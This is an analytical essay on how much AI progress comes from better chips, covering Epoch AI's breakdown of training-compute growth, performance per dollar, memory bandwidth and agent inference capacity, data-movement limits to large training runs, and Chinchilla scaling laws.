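The forum post *the pace of progress 4 years later* finds it hard to judge an earlier forecast that AI performance would rise with transistor scaling, because designers put so many of the new transistors into systolic arrays. A rough calculation shows why the effects of smaller transistors and better design are hard to separate. It assumes that every chip has the H100's 814 mm² die and a 700-watt power limit, and that Dally is right about the 2.5-fold gain per watt. The table gives speeds in trillions of operations per second, counting 32-bit operations for the K20X and 8-bit operations with sparsity for the H100.

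| | 28 nm process | 4N process |
|---|---|---|
| K20X design | 6 | 29 |
| H100 design | 200 | 4,000 |

The top-left figure is the K20X's real speed, scaled up to the larger die. On the 4N process, the old design would have plenty of transistors but would need about 2,700 watts to run them all at full speed, so at 700 watts it reaches only 29 trillion operations per second. At 28 nm, the H100 design is limited by die space rather than power. With 7.8 times fewer transistors and a clock 2.5 times slower, its speed falls to about 200 trillion operations per second, and it draws only about 90 watts.

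The better process improves the old design by a factor of 5 and the new one by a factor of 20. The better design gives a factor of 36 on the old process and about 140 on the new one. If the two improvements were independent, combining them would give a factor of about 180. The actual gain is 700, nearly four times as much. Matrix units and short number formats reduce the energy per operation enough for the chip to run its extra transistors, and the extra transistors give the designer room for more matrix units.

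These figures support Dally's ranking but not his factor of 2.5. Design contributes more than manufacturing on either process, even for a developer who trains in 16 bits without sparsity and gets only a quarter of the design gain. But a company that kept making 28 nm chips would have lost up to a factor of 20, not 2.5. The weakest assumption is that clock speed depends only on the process. A designer limited to 28 nm would probably use some of the spare power to run the chip faster, which would reduce the loss.

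*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, comes closest to a proper test by calculating the effect of moving one design from 12 nm to 3 nm. Compute density rises 6.7-fold and clock speed about 2.2-fold, so raw computing power rises 14.5-fold. Suppose a language model spends 64 of every 100 seconds on arithmetic, 26 waiting for memory bandwidth and 10 on other delays. The arithmetic and the other delays each shrink to about 4 seconds, but the memory time stays at 26. The total falls to 34 seconds, so the chip is only 2.9 times as fast. That result assumes fixed memory bandwidth, although better factories also improve memory chips.

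*Defying Moore* also models a specialised 12 nm design called Galileo. In simulation, it trains networks 2.2 times as fast as Nvidia's 7 nm A100, on a much smaller die. This is the strongest evidence that design can make up for an older node, which matters to Chinese companies that can't get newer ones. Galileo trains only 1.1 times as fast as the 5 nm H100, and that comparison uses the H100's slower, 350-watt version. To match the H100's peak speed, Galileo would need a die larger than the printing equipment allows. Nobody has built Galileo, so its real performance could be worse.

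A controlled test would use four chips: an old and a new design, each made on an old and a new node. All four would need the same die area, power limit and memory, and would train the same model to the same accuracy. Comparing the same design on both nodes would show how much manufacturing contributes, and comparing the two designs on one node would show how much design contributes. Chip companies have little reason to pay for this experiment, since each version would need its own costly engineering and at least two of the chips would be obsolete by the time they were made.

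## How much of the growth in training compute comes from better chips

Training compute has grown because developers have used faster chips, used more of them, and run them for longer. Epoch AI measured these three factors for 63 frontier models released since 2018. Each model was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and the sample excludes fine-tuned versions of existing models. Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential trend to each factor.

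| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Logarithm of growth | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 0.344 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 0.525 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 0.425 | 33% |
| All three multiplied | 3.65 | | 1.294 | |

The factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the total. For chip speed, that is 0.344 ÷ 1.294, or 27%. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. In a typical year, faster chips supplied half a doubling of training compute, longer runs about 0.6 of a doubling and extra chips about three-quarters.

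Training compute grew by a factor of 4.17 a year, somewhat more than 3.65. Developers don't disclose all three numbers for every model, so each trend is based on a slightly different set of models. For the models with all three, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year. Faster chips account for 24% of the 4.17-fold annual growth.

The match between 4.27 and 4.17 is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI calculates the training compute of some models from these same numbers. Its separate data on AI supercomputers are a better check. Epoch AI finds that the performance of the leading supercomputers has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2019, and the growth rates for chip speed and number of chips in those data multiply to 2.4.

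The shares change moderately with the choice of models. If the sample includes only the five largest models at any time, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, presumably because it captures more of the switch to matrix units. With the other two rates unchanged, faster chips would then account for about a third of the growth. Epoch AI left out utilisation because it had figures for only 22 models. Among those, utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for 7% of the growth.

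Epoch AI also usually assumed 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units when a developer hadn't disclosed a model's number format. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, reports that major labs now widely train with 8-bit numbers. A lab that did so without disclosing it had up to twice the speed that the analysis assumes, so 1.41 may be too low for recent years.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

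A developer who starts a training run commits to the chips and methods available that day, while a competitor who starts later can use better ones. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3 times a year and the improvement in hardware price-performance at 1.35 times a year. Waiting a year therefore makes each dollar go about 4.05 times as far. If the model has to be ready by a fixed date, a run of T years gives effective compute in proportion to:

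T ÷ 4.05^T

This is highest when T is 1 ÷ ln 4.05 years, or about 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. A 12-month run gives 6% less and an 18-month run gives 30% less, even though it uses the chips for more than twice as long as the 8.6-month run. The estimate has a wide range, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is so uncertain.

Since 2020, training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, if chip speed and the number of chips kept growing at the rates in the table, training compute would grow only 2.4-fold a year. To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold, by building clusters faster or by splitting runs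 across several sites. If the number of chips kept growing 1.7-fold a year, faster chips would account for 40% of the growth in compute instead of 27%, but only because total growth had slowed.

### What the number of chips hides

Splitting compute growth into chip speed and number of chips leaves out the price of the chips. At 16 bits, the H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100. In early 2023 it also cost about 2.5 times as much ($30,000, compared with the roughly $12,000 that Epoch AI lists for an A100), so each dollar bought only about 27% more performance. If a developer replaced 10,000 A100s with 10,000 H100s, the split would attribute the whole gain in compute to faster chips, although the price of the developer's chips had risen from $120 million to $300 million.

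Epoch AI estimated how much peak performance buyers got per dollar from 2023 to 2025, across 24 chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, it multiplied each chip's peak performance by the number sold, added up the results and divided by total spending in 2025 dollars. Each chip's performance per dollar is therefore weighted by what buyers spent on it. To compare number formats, Epoch AI multiplied operations per second by bits per number, so a chip's measured performance stays the same if halving the bits doubles its speed.

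On this measure, performance per dollar rose by an average of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. But until mid-2024, while most spending went on H100s and closely related chips, it grew by only 6% a year. It then doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. By the last quarter of 2025, the Blackwell-based GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79% of spending. The GB200 gave 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300 gave 2.33 times as much.

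Because the series is flat at first and then steep, its average growth depends on how it is calculated. The 49% comes from a trend fitted to all 12 quarters. Comparing the first quarter with the last gives about 40% a year.

Some of the improvement in performance per dollar didn't come from better chips. The H100's performance per dollar rose 25% between early 2023 and late 2025 because its price fell to $26,000 and inflation reduced the value of the dollar. The mix of buyers also changed. In mid-2024, a tenth of spending went on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, which gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. By the end of 2025, the H20 no longer appeared in the figures.

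Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips near cost, so Google's TPU v6e appears to offer almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. This affects the level of the performance-per-dollar series more than its growth. For the Nvidia products listed separately in the data, performance per dollar rose about 46% a year from the first quarter to the last, slightly faster than for all chips together.

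Using peak speeds is a more serious problem, because the newest chips are unusually fast at 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the B300, a close relative of the GB300, a peak of 14,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, or 56,000 and 36,000 when multiplied by the number of bits. Epoch AI's figure for the GB300, about 200 times the performance of a P100, fits the 4-bit speed much better. A developer who trains in 8 bits would get about a third less performance from a GB300 than the series implies. Lowering the GB300's performance by a third reduces the growth between the first and last quarters from 40% to about 30% a year.

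### Why estimates of chip progress disagree

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT studied a much longer period, using data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted one exponential trend to all the chips and another to the best chip of each year. To pick the best chip, they took those with a published price and compared their average peak speed across 16, 32 and 64 bits. At 16 bits, speed doubled every 1.32 years for the best chips and every 1.43 years for the whole group.

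The launch price of the best chips rose 22.7% a year, and their power consumption rose 8.6%. At the trend rates, speed rose 12,000-fold and price 40-fold over 18 years, so speed per dollar rose about 300-fold. Nvidia rarely publishes official prices for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis. They also didn't adjust prices for inflation, so their estimate slightly understates the gain per dollar.

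Other estimates come from two Epoch AI studies, one from 2023 of 47 AI chips and an older one of 470 GPUs. The table converts their doubling times into annual growth. The 38% in the second row is the growth in speed divided by the growth in price.

| Chips | Period | Speed measured | Growth in speed | Growth in speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's leading chips (Huang's law) | 2016–2024 | Shortest format, latest chip with sparsity | 138% | |
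| Nvidia's best data-centre chip each year | 2007–2025 | 16-bit, matrix units where available | 69% | 38% |
| 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit, matrix units where available | 62% | 41% |
| Chips used for frontier models | Since 2018 | Known or assumed training format | 41% | |
| 47 AI chips | 2010–2023 | 32-bit, ordinary cores | 35% | 39% |
| 470 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 32-bit, ordinary cores | 35% | 33% |
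| 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | Operations multiplied by bits | | 49% |

Estimates of growth in chip speed range from 35% to 138% a year, but estimates of growth in speed per dollar range only from 33% to 49%. This is partly because Nvidia charges more for faster chips, so studies that focus on the best chips find faster growth in both speed and price.

Huang's law gives the highest figure because it mixes number formats. The version that Nvidia presented in 2024 compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the P100 with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, with sparsity, on a Blackwell chip. The shorter format accounts for a factor of four and sparsity for a factor of two. Without them, speed rose about 130-fold in eight years, or 84% a year, which is still faster than the 69% a year for the best chips since 2007. The eight years begin just before Nvidia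 introduced matrix units, and a one-off jump like that raises the annual average more over a short period.

Matrix units also explain most of the gap between the MIT study and Epoch AI's 2023 trends. Epoch AI measured the trend for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and reported the switch to 16-bit matrix units separately, as a further gain of roughly tenfold. Spread over the 13 years of its data, a tenfold gain is about 19% a year. Compounded with the 35% trend, that gives annual growth of 61%, almost the same as the MIT study's 62%. The two studies therefore differ mainly in whether they count the gain from matrix units as part of the trend.

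Del Sozzo and colleagues include the jump from matrix units because ordinary cores and matrix units share space on the same die, so a designer can give up some of one to get more of the other. This is sensible for measuring past progress but less useful for forecasting, because chips can only switch to matrix units once. Speed grew by only 41% a year for the chips behind frontier models, partly because that series starts after Nvidia introduced the V100 and so leaves out the jump.

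A buyer can also get more speed by switching from a mid-range chip to a top one, even if neither chip has improved. In the study of 470 GPUs, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years overall but every 2.07 years for those common in machine-learning research. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI suspected that part of it came from researchers moving to better GPUs over time.

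### The growth of new computing capacity

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, a 49% annual gain in performance per dollar accounts for 44% of the 2.5-fold growth (ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 = 0.399 / 0.916). The two ends of the interval for the 49% estimate give shares of 34% and 55%.

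Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives 1.68, which implies that spending grew by 68% a year. That is close to the growth in the largest cloud companies' capital spending, which Epoch AI estimated at about 70% a year in May 2026.

But the 49% rate covers 2023 to 2025, while the 2.5-fold growth runs from 2024 into 2026. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for spending and performance per dollar allow a comparison over the same years. In the table, computing power is spending multiplied by performance per dollar.

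| | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought | Share due to performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | × 3.1 | × 1.23 | × 3.8 | 15% |
| 2024 to 2025 | × 1.6 | × 1.91 | × 3.1 | 57% |
| 2023 to 2025 | × 5.0 | × 2.35 | × 11.9 | 35% |

Better value accounts for only 15% of the growth in the first year but 57% in the second, when Blackwell arrived. Two-fifths is therefore a reasonable average over a change of chip generation but a poor estimate for any single year. The 57% also depends on using the GB300's 4-bit speed. Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents, which uses 8-bit speeds, shows new capacity growing 2.7-fold in 2025, which would reduce the share to about half.

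Growth may have slowed a little during 2026, although the evidence isn't statistically significant. Buyers may also have been between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin in the quarter that ended in July. Google was moving to a newer generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled.

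Much of this capacity runs models for customers instead of training new ones. Still, the cost of training runs suggests a similar share. It has grown 2.4-fold a year, which leaves about 39% of the growth in training compute to come from better chips, higher utilisation and anything else that increases the number of operations per dollar.

### If chips had stopped improving

The share of growth that comes from better chips depends on what would have stayed the same without them. It is 27% if developers would have used the same number of chips for the same time, and roughly two-fifths if they would have spent the same amount of money. The share is different again if they would have used the same amount of electricity. OpenAI's data-centre power grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity rose about 17-fold, from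 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. More electricity accounts for about four-fifths of that growth, and more computation per watt accounts for the rest.

Developers might not have spent the same, however, since their budgets may themselves respond to the price of computation. Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand. Here it is roughly the percentage by which developers increase the computation they buy when its price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is e, and chips had given no better value, new capacity would have grown each year by a factor of:

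2.5 ÷ 1.49^e

| Elasticity | Response to cheaper computation | Annual growth without better chips | Share due to better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buy the same amount and save money | 2.5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | Buy somewhat more but spend less | 2.0 | 22% |
| 1 | Spend the same | 1.7 | 44% |
| 2 | Spend more | 1.1 | 87% |

If the elasticity were about 2.3, better chips would explain all of the growth. The accounting share of 44% equals the share caused by better chips only if the elasticity is 1.

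The spending figures give little support to a very high elasticity. Spending tripled between 2023 and 2024, when a dollar bought only 23% more computation, and grew 1.6-fold the next year, when a dollar bought 91% more. If cheaper computation were the main influence on budgets, spending should have grown faster in the second year. But ChatGPT's success had set off a rush of orders in 2023, and companies may take more than a year to adjust their budgets to better chips. Two annual comparisons aren't enough to separate these effects.

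In a chip shortage, when factories are already selling everything they can make, developers can't compensate for slower chips by buying more of them, however much they are willing to pay. Without improvements in chip speed, training compute would then have grown by a factor of about 3.0 a year instead of 4.2.

If chips had not improved, developers could have made up some of the loss in other ways. Only algorithmic progress would have given them a reason to delay starting a training run, so the best length for a run would have risen from 8.6 to 10.9 months. Owners would also have had less reason to replace old chips, so more would have stayed in use. But the longer run would have increased training compute by only 27%, less than one year's improvement in chip speed, and developers could have made that change only once.

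## Memory and links between chips: what peak speed leaves out

Most estimates of chip progress use peak speed, which is how fast a chip calculates when the numbers it needs are already in place. Peak speed overstates what a chip can do on some work and misses most of the improvement on other work. The second kind includes the work of agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 does about 25 times as much simulated agent work as an H100, although its 8-bit peak speed is only 2.5 times as high, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Most of that gap has to do with how numbers reach the arithmetic circuits from memory and other chips.

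### Operations per byte

The arithmetic intensity of a calculation is the number of operations it does for each byte (eight bits) it moves to or from memory. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. Together they set a ceiling on speed, known as the roofline rule:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and bandwidth × operations per byte

On a graph, attainable speed rises with intensity and then levels off at the chip's peak speed, like a roof. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends this analysis for judging how well a chip suits a task.

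Nvidia's GB200 has a peak speed of 10^16 operations per second at 4 bits and a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes (8 × 10^12 bytes) per second, so it must do 1,250 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to reach that peak. The table applies the rule to a layer with 8,000 × 8,000 parameters, first with 8,000 tokens at once and then with a single token. Parameters and inputs take 4 bits each, and outputs take 16.

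| | 8,000 tokens | One token |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.0 × 10^12 | 1.3 × 10^8 |
| Bytes moved | 1.9 × 10^8 | 3.2 × 10^7 |
| Operations per byte | 5,300 | 4 |
| Bandwidth × operations per byte | 4.3 × 10^16 | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| Attainable speed | 10^16 | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| Share of peak | 100% | 0.3% |

When the model processes a single token, each parameter takes up half a byte and is used in only one multiplication and one addition. Doubling the chip's peak speed would not make this calculation faster.

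Training on existing text resembles the first column because the chip can process many tokens together, so peak speed multiplied by a typical utilisation is a reasonable guide to training speed. Generating text resembles the second column because the model must finish each token before starting the next. A server can raise the intensity by generating text for many users at once, because it then reads the parameters once for all of them. In this example, it would need about 390 users to reach peak speed, counting the extra inputs and outputs that each user adds.

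### A trillion-parameter model on one rack

A transformer keeps a KV cache, a set of numbers for every token so far, which it uses to compare a new token with the earlier ones. Each user's cache is different, so the server has to read each one separately.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 GB200s. In its example, each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read in 0.87 milliseconds. Reading them once for each of the 1,000 output tokens takes 868 milliseconds, however many users share the rack. Each user's cache adds about 0.5 milliseconds of reading over the whole reply. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user, including 1 millisecond to process the prompt.

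While the rack generates tokens for one group of users, its idle arithmetic circuits can process the next group's prompts. The total time is then roughly the longer of the arithmetic time and the data-movement time.

| Users at once | Arithmetic (ms) | Moving data (ms) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 767 |
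| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,869 | 667,000 | 333 |

Up to 869 users, memory is the limit, and extra users make the rack much more productive while slowing each reply only moderately. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit and extra users only make everyone wait longer. (One step of Epoch AI's calculation gives a lower figure for the arithmetic, which would move the crossover to nearly 1,100 users.)

Real racks are slower. Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 test runs of a closely related language model and found that chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The low bandwidth figure also reflects the time spent sending data between chips, which Epoch's model leaves out.

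Software can change the balance too. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so reading the parameters once can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples generation speed and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

### Stacked memory and advanced packaging

Memory bandwidth is the number of data connections between memory and processor multiplied by the speed of each. An ordinary graphics-memory chip has 32 connections, while a stack of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Nvidia's Blackwell chips has 1,024. At 8 billion bits per second per connection, each stack delivers about 1 terabyte per second, and a GB200 has eight stacks.

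To make a stack, the manufacturer etches narrow holes through memory dies and fills them with copper. It grinds the dies thin and bonds eight or twelve of them on top of one another, so that the copper columns line up and carry signals vertically through the stack. A base die at the bottom connects the columns to the outside.

An ordinary circuit board can't fit 8,000 data wires into the space beside a processor. Advanced packaging solves this with an interposer, an intermediate layer with much finer wiring. In TSMC's CoWoS process, the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on this layer, at most a few millimetres apart. The short wires also use less energy per bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia has used HBM in data-centre GPUs since 2016, while its desktop cards still use cheaper graphics memory.

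Packaging also makes it practical to build one GPU from two dies. Nvidia's K80 already had two dies, but they communicated through a relatively slow switch on the circuit board. Blackwell's dies have a direct, much faster connection.

### What rack-scale links add

A trillion-parameter model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide it among several. Suppose that in the toy layer from earlier, one chip holds the parameters 5 and 6 and another holds 7 and 8. For the first output, the first chip calculates 1 × 5 = 5 and the second calculates 2 × 7 = 14. One then has to send its result to the other to get the total, 19. With many chips, each has to receive about two numbers for every output that all of them need, according to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). This exchange happens in layer after layer, so slow links would cancel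 the benefit of dividing the work.

NVLink is Nvidia's system for linking GPUs. On the H100, it has seven times the bandwidth of PCIe 5.0, the standard connection inside servers, according to Epoch AI's figures. H100 servers usually join eight GPUs with NVLink. A GB300 rack joins 72, each with 1.8 terabytes per second of link bandwidth, for a total of 130 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware.

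The larger group generates faster because each chip reads a smaller share of the parameters. Eight chips with the GB200's bandwidth need 7.8 milliseconds to read Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes, while 72 such chips, with the same peak speed per chip, need 0.87 milliseconds.

### Arithmetic has outgrown memory

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory size and bandwidth of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years over the 18 years to 2025, while arithmetic speed doubled in well under two years. At those rates, 16-bit speed rises about 130-fold in a decade and bandwidth about eightfold, a growing gap that engineers call the memory wall. To use the newer chip's full speed, a program would have to do 16 times as many operations for each byte it moves to or from memory.

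For the world's AI chips as a whole, however, Epoch AI estimates that total memory bandwidth is growing faster than total arithmetic speed, at 4.1-fold a year compared with 3.4-fold. It puts the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second. Total bandwidth can grow faster because buyers are also choosing chips with more of it. Epoch AI calculates the total by multiplying shipments of each chip model by that model's bandwidth. The main difficulty is that Nvidia reports combined sales for the H100 and the H200, which has faster memory.

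The two findings are compatible. The MIT study's long-term trend shows arithmetic improving more than memory with each generation of GPUs, while in the chips that companies have bought since 2022, the two have improved at nearly the same rate. But HBM is in short supply, so that balance may be expensive to maintain.

### An index for running agents

Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by modelling memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip can serve, relative to one GB300. For agent work, FLOP/s alone understates the GB300's advantage over the H100 by a factor of ten.

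The GB300 has about 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth and 3.6 times its memory, and no single specification is close to 25 times better. But these advantages compound, as a rough calculation with Kimi K2.6 shows. A 128,000-token agent conversation needs a KV cache of about 4.5 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and the model's parameters take up 500 of them, which leaves room for 31 such conversations, or about four per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes and also needs only one copy of the parameters, so it has room for about 4,500 conversations. That is 63 per chip, or 16 times as many as on the H100 server, before counting any difference in speed.

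The links between chips explain part of this. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index gives a GB300 in a 72-chip rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, which has the same silicon but is linked in groups of eight.

Memory can also reduce the arithmetic a chip has to do. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step. If the server has kept the KV cache from the previous step, it only has to process what is new. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says long conversations strain HBM capacity and force operators to move caches into slower memory or onto disks. Nexithon Technologies reports that the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested this on a server with eight B300s and 512 active coding sessions. With HBM alone, 60% of the prompt processing repeated earlier work. Adding shared flash storage for the caches raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold.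 WEKA sells such storage, so it had an interest in the result, but the test ran for eight hours per configuration on identical GPUs.

The index is a model, and a different workload would give a different ratio. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agent tasks vary widely in how much bandwidth and memory they need per operation. Nvidia's own measurements suggest that the index's result is at least plausible. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 supports 57.5 agents at once and an H200 only 1.4, a 41-fold gap, although the H200 has more memory than the H100.

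Such ratios also depend on how fast each user's reply has to be. Nexithon Technologies quotes test results for Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at once, the rack produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only 32 tokens per second and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, but the rack produced only 804. A vendor can therefore make a new system look much better by choosing a reply speed that the old one can barely reach. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Koparkar (2026) says that Vera Rubin racks produce up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 racks on agent work. That figure is a maximum, and the gain could be much smaller at other reply speeds.

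Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales data. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's May article had projected growth of 3.4-fold a year, but it assumed that every chip was already in a 72-chip rack, so it left out the gain from moving from smaller servers to racks.

If spending on chips grew by about 68% a year, as the earlier estimate implies, better value for money accounts for 46% of the growth in raw computing power and 66% of the growth in capacity to run agents, both on a logarithmic scale. The periods don't match exactly, and some of the extra gain comes from racks and links, but peak speed clearly understates hardware's contribution to running agents.

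### Why token generation matters for capability

When models produce long outputs, generation speed affects what they can do as well as what they cost to run. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents produce even more text. Agent tasks use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to OpenRouter data that Koparkar cites. With a fixed number of chips and a deadline, faster generation lets a model try more approaches or check more of its work.

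Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The longer outputs of reasoning models probably explain only part of the difference, because developers have also put much of their effort into these models.

Generation is now part of training too. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. Suppose the chips reach 5% utilisation while generating, because memory limits them, and 40% while training on the tokens. Generation then accounts for a quarter of the operations but 73% of the time. Doubling peak speed alone would shorten the process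 by 14%, and doubling bandwidth alone would shorten it by 36%.

A developer who used the faster memory to run more attempts would get a better-trained model from chips with the same peak speed. Estimates of training compute that multiply the number of chips, time and a standard utilisation can also be too high, because a run that consists largely of generation does far fewer operations than that utilisation implies.

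### How far a training run can spread

Data movement may eventually limit even ordinary training on text. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled runs that must finish within three months, so larger runs need more chips. They considered every way of dividing the work: by training examples, within each matrix, by layer, and by expert (the separately activated parts of a mixture-of-experts model).

Dividing a matrix product among more chips reduces the advantage of large matrices. With eight times as many chips, each does an eighth as much arithmetic but moves a quarter as much data, so its operations per byte fall by half. With enough chips, the links can no longer deliver data fast enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

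Delay sets a second limit. Even a tiny message takes some time to arrive, and training has to process one layer after another and one batch of examples after another. If a run uses ten times as many tokens with batches of the same size, it has to fit ten times as many steps into the same three months. Adding chips can't make a step shorter than the time its messages take.

| Size of run (FLOP) | What happens in the model |
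|---|---|
| About 10^28 | Utilisation starts to fall with most 2024 technology |
| About 10^30 | Utilisation starts to fall even with specialised fast links between servers |
| About 10^31 | Delays make a three-month run impossible |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that better links can raise the limit by at most a factor of 100. Going further would take larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, and both could make training less effective. They ignore some data movement and assume that tokens spread evenly among the experts, so real runs could hit the limits sooner.

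Newer hardware has probably moved the first limit, though perhaps not by much, because two effects nearly cancel. The GB300 has about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed but only twice its NVLink bandwidth, so it has to do 25% more operations per byte received over the links to reach its peak speed. But a run of a given size needs fewer GB300s, so each chip gets a larger share of the work and does 36% more operations per byte.

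Connecting 72 chips instead of eight helps more, because more of the traffic stays on fast links. But a three-month run of 10^28 FLOP at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation would need about 1.3 million GB300s in some 18,000 racks, and a great deal of data would still pass between the racks. Larger racks also do little to reduce the delays that set the final limit.

No known training run has been large enough to test these predictions. Grok 4's training used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a twentieth of the amount at which utilisation is predicted to start falling. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing about 4.2-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach that amount in the second half of 2027.

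## How much of capability growth comes from compute

Faster chips can make AI more capable only if larger training runs produce better models. For language models, the relationship between training scale and performance is regular enough to write as a formula, called a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that the loss (the error in predicting the next token) falls as a power law with model size, dataset size and training compute, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts.

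### What ten times the compute buys

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a law now named after Chinchilla, one of their models. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, it is:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ tokens^0.28

No amount of training gets the loss below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, called the reducible loss, is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as the training data grows. Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, each compute budget has one best combination of model size and training data.

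| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of parameters | 41 billion | 117 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 4.0 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Loss from limited model size | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Total loss | 1.911 | 1.845 |

Training with ten times the compute lowers the total loss by 3% and the reducible part, which is the part that scaling can remove, by 30%. Halving the reducible part takes about 90 times the compute. Compute for frontier training runs grows 4.2-fold a year, which shrinks the reducible part by a fifth annually. If compute grew only through faster chips, at 1.41-fold a year, the reducible part would shrink by 5% annually.

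The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token. A loss of 1.911 therefore means a typical probability of 14.8%, and 1.845 means 15.8%. Ten times the compute raised this probability by only one percentage point, but the loss doesn't directly show which tasks the larger model has learned to do.

A model's loss after pretraining helps predict how well it will respond to further training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's loss after the first stage predicted how many puzzles it would solve after the second. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says the makers of the coding tool Cursor found the same link in their own model.

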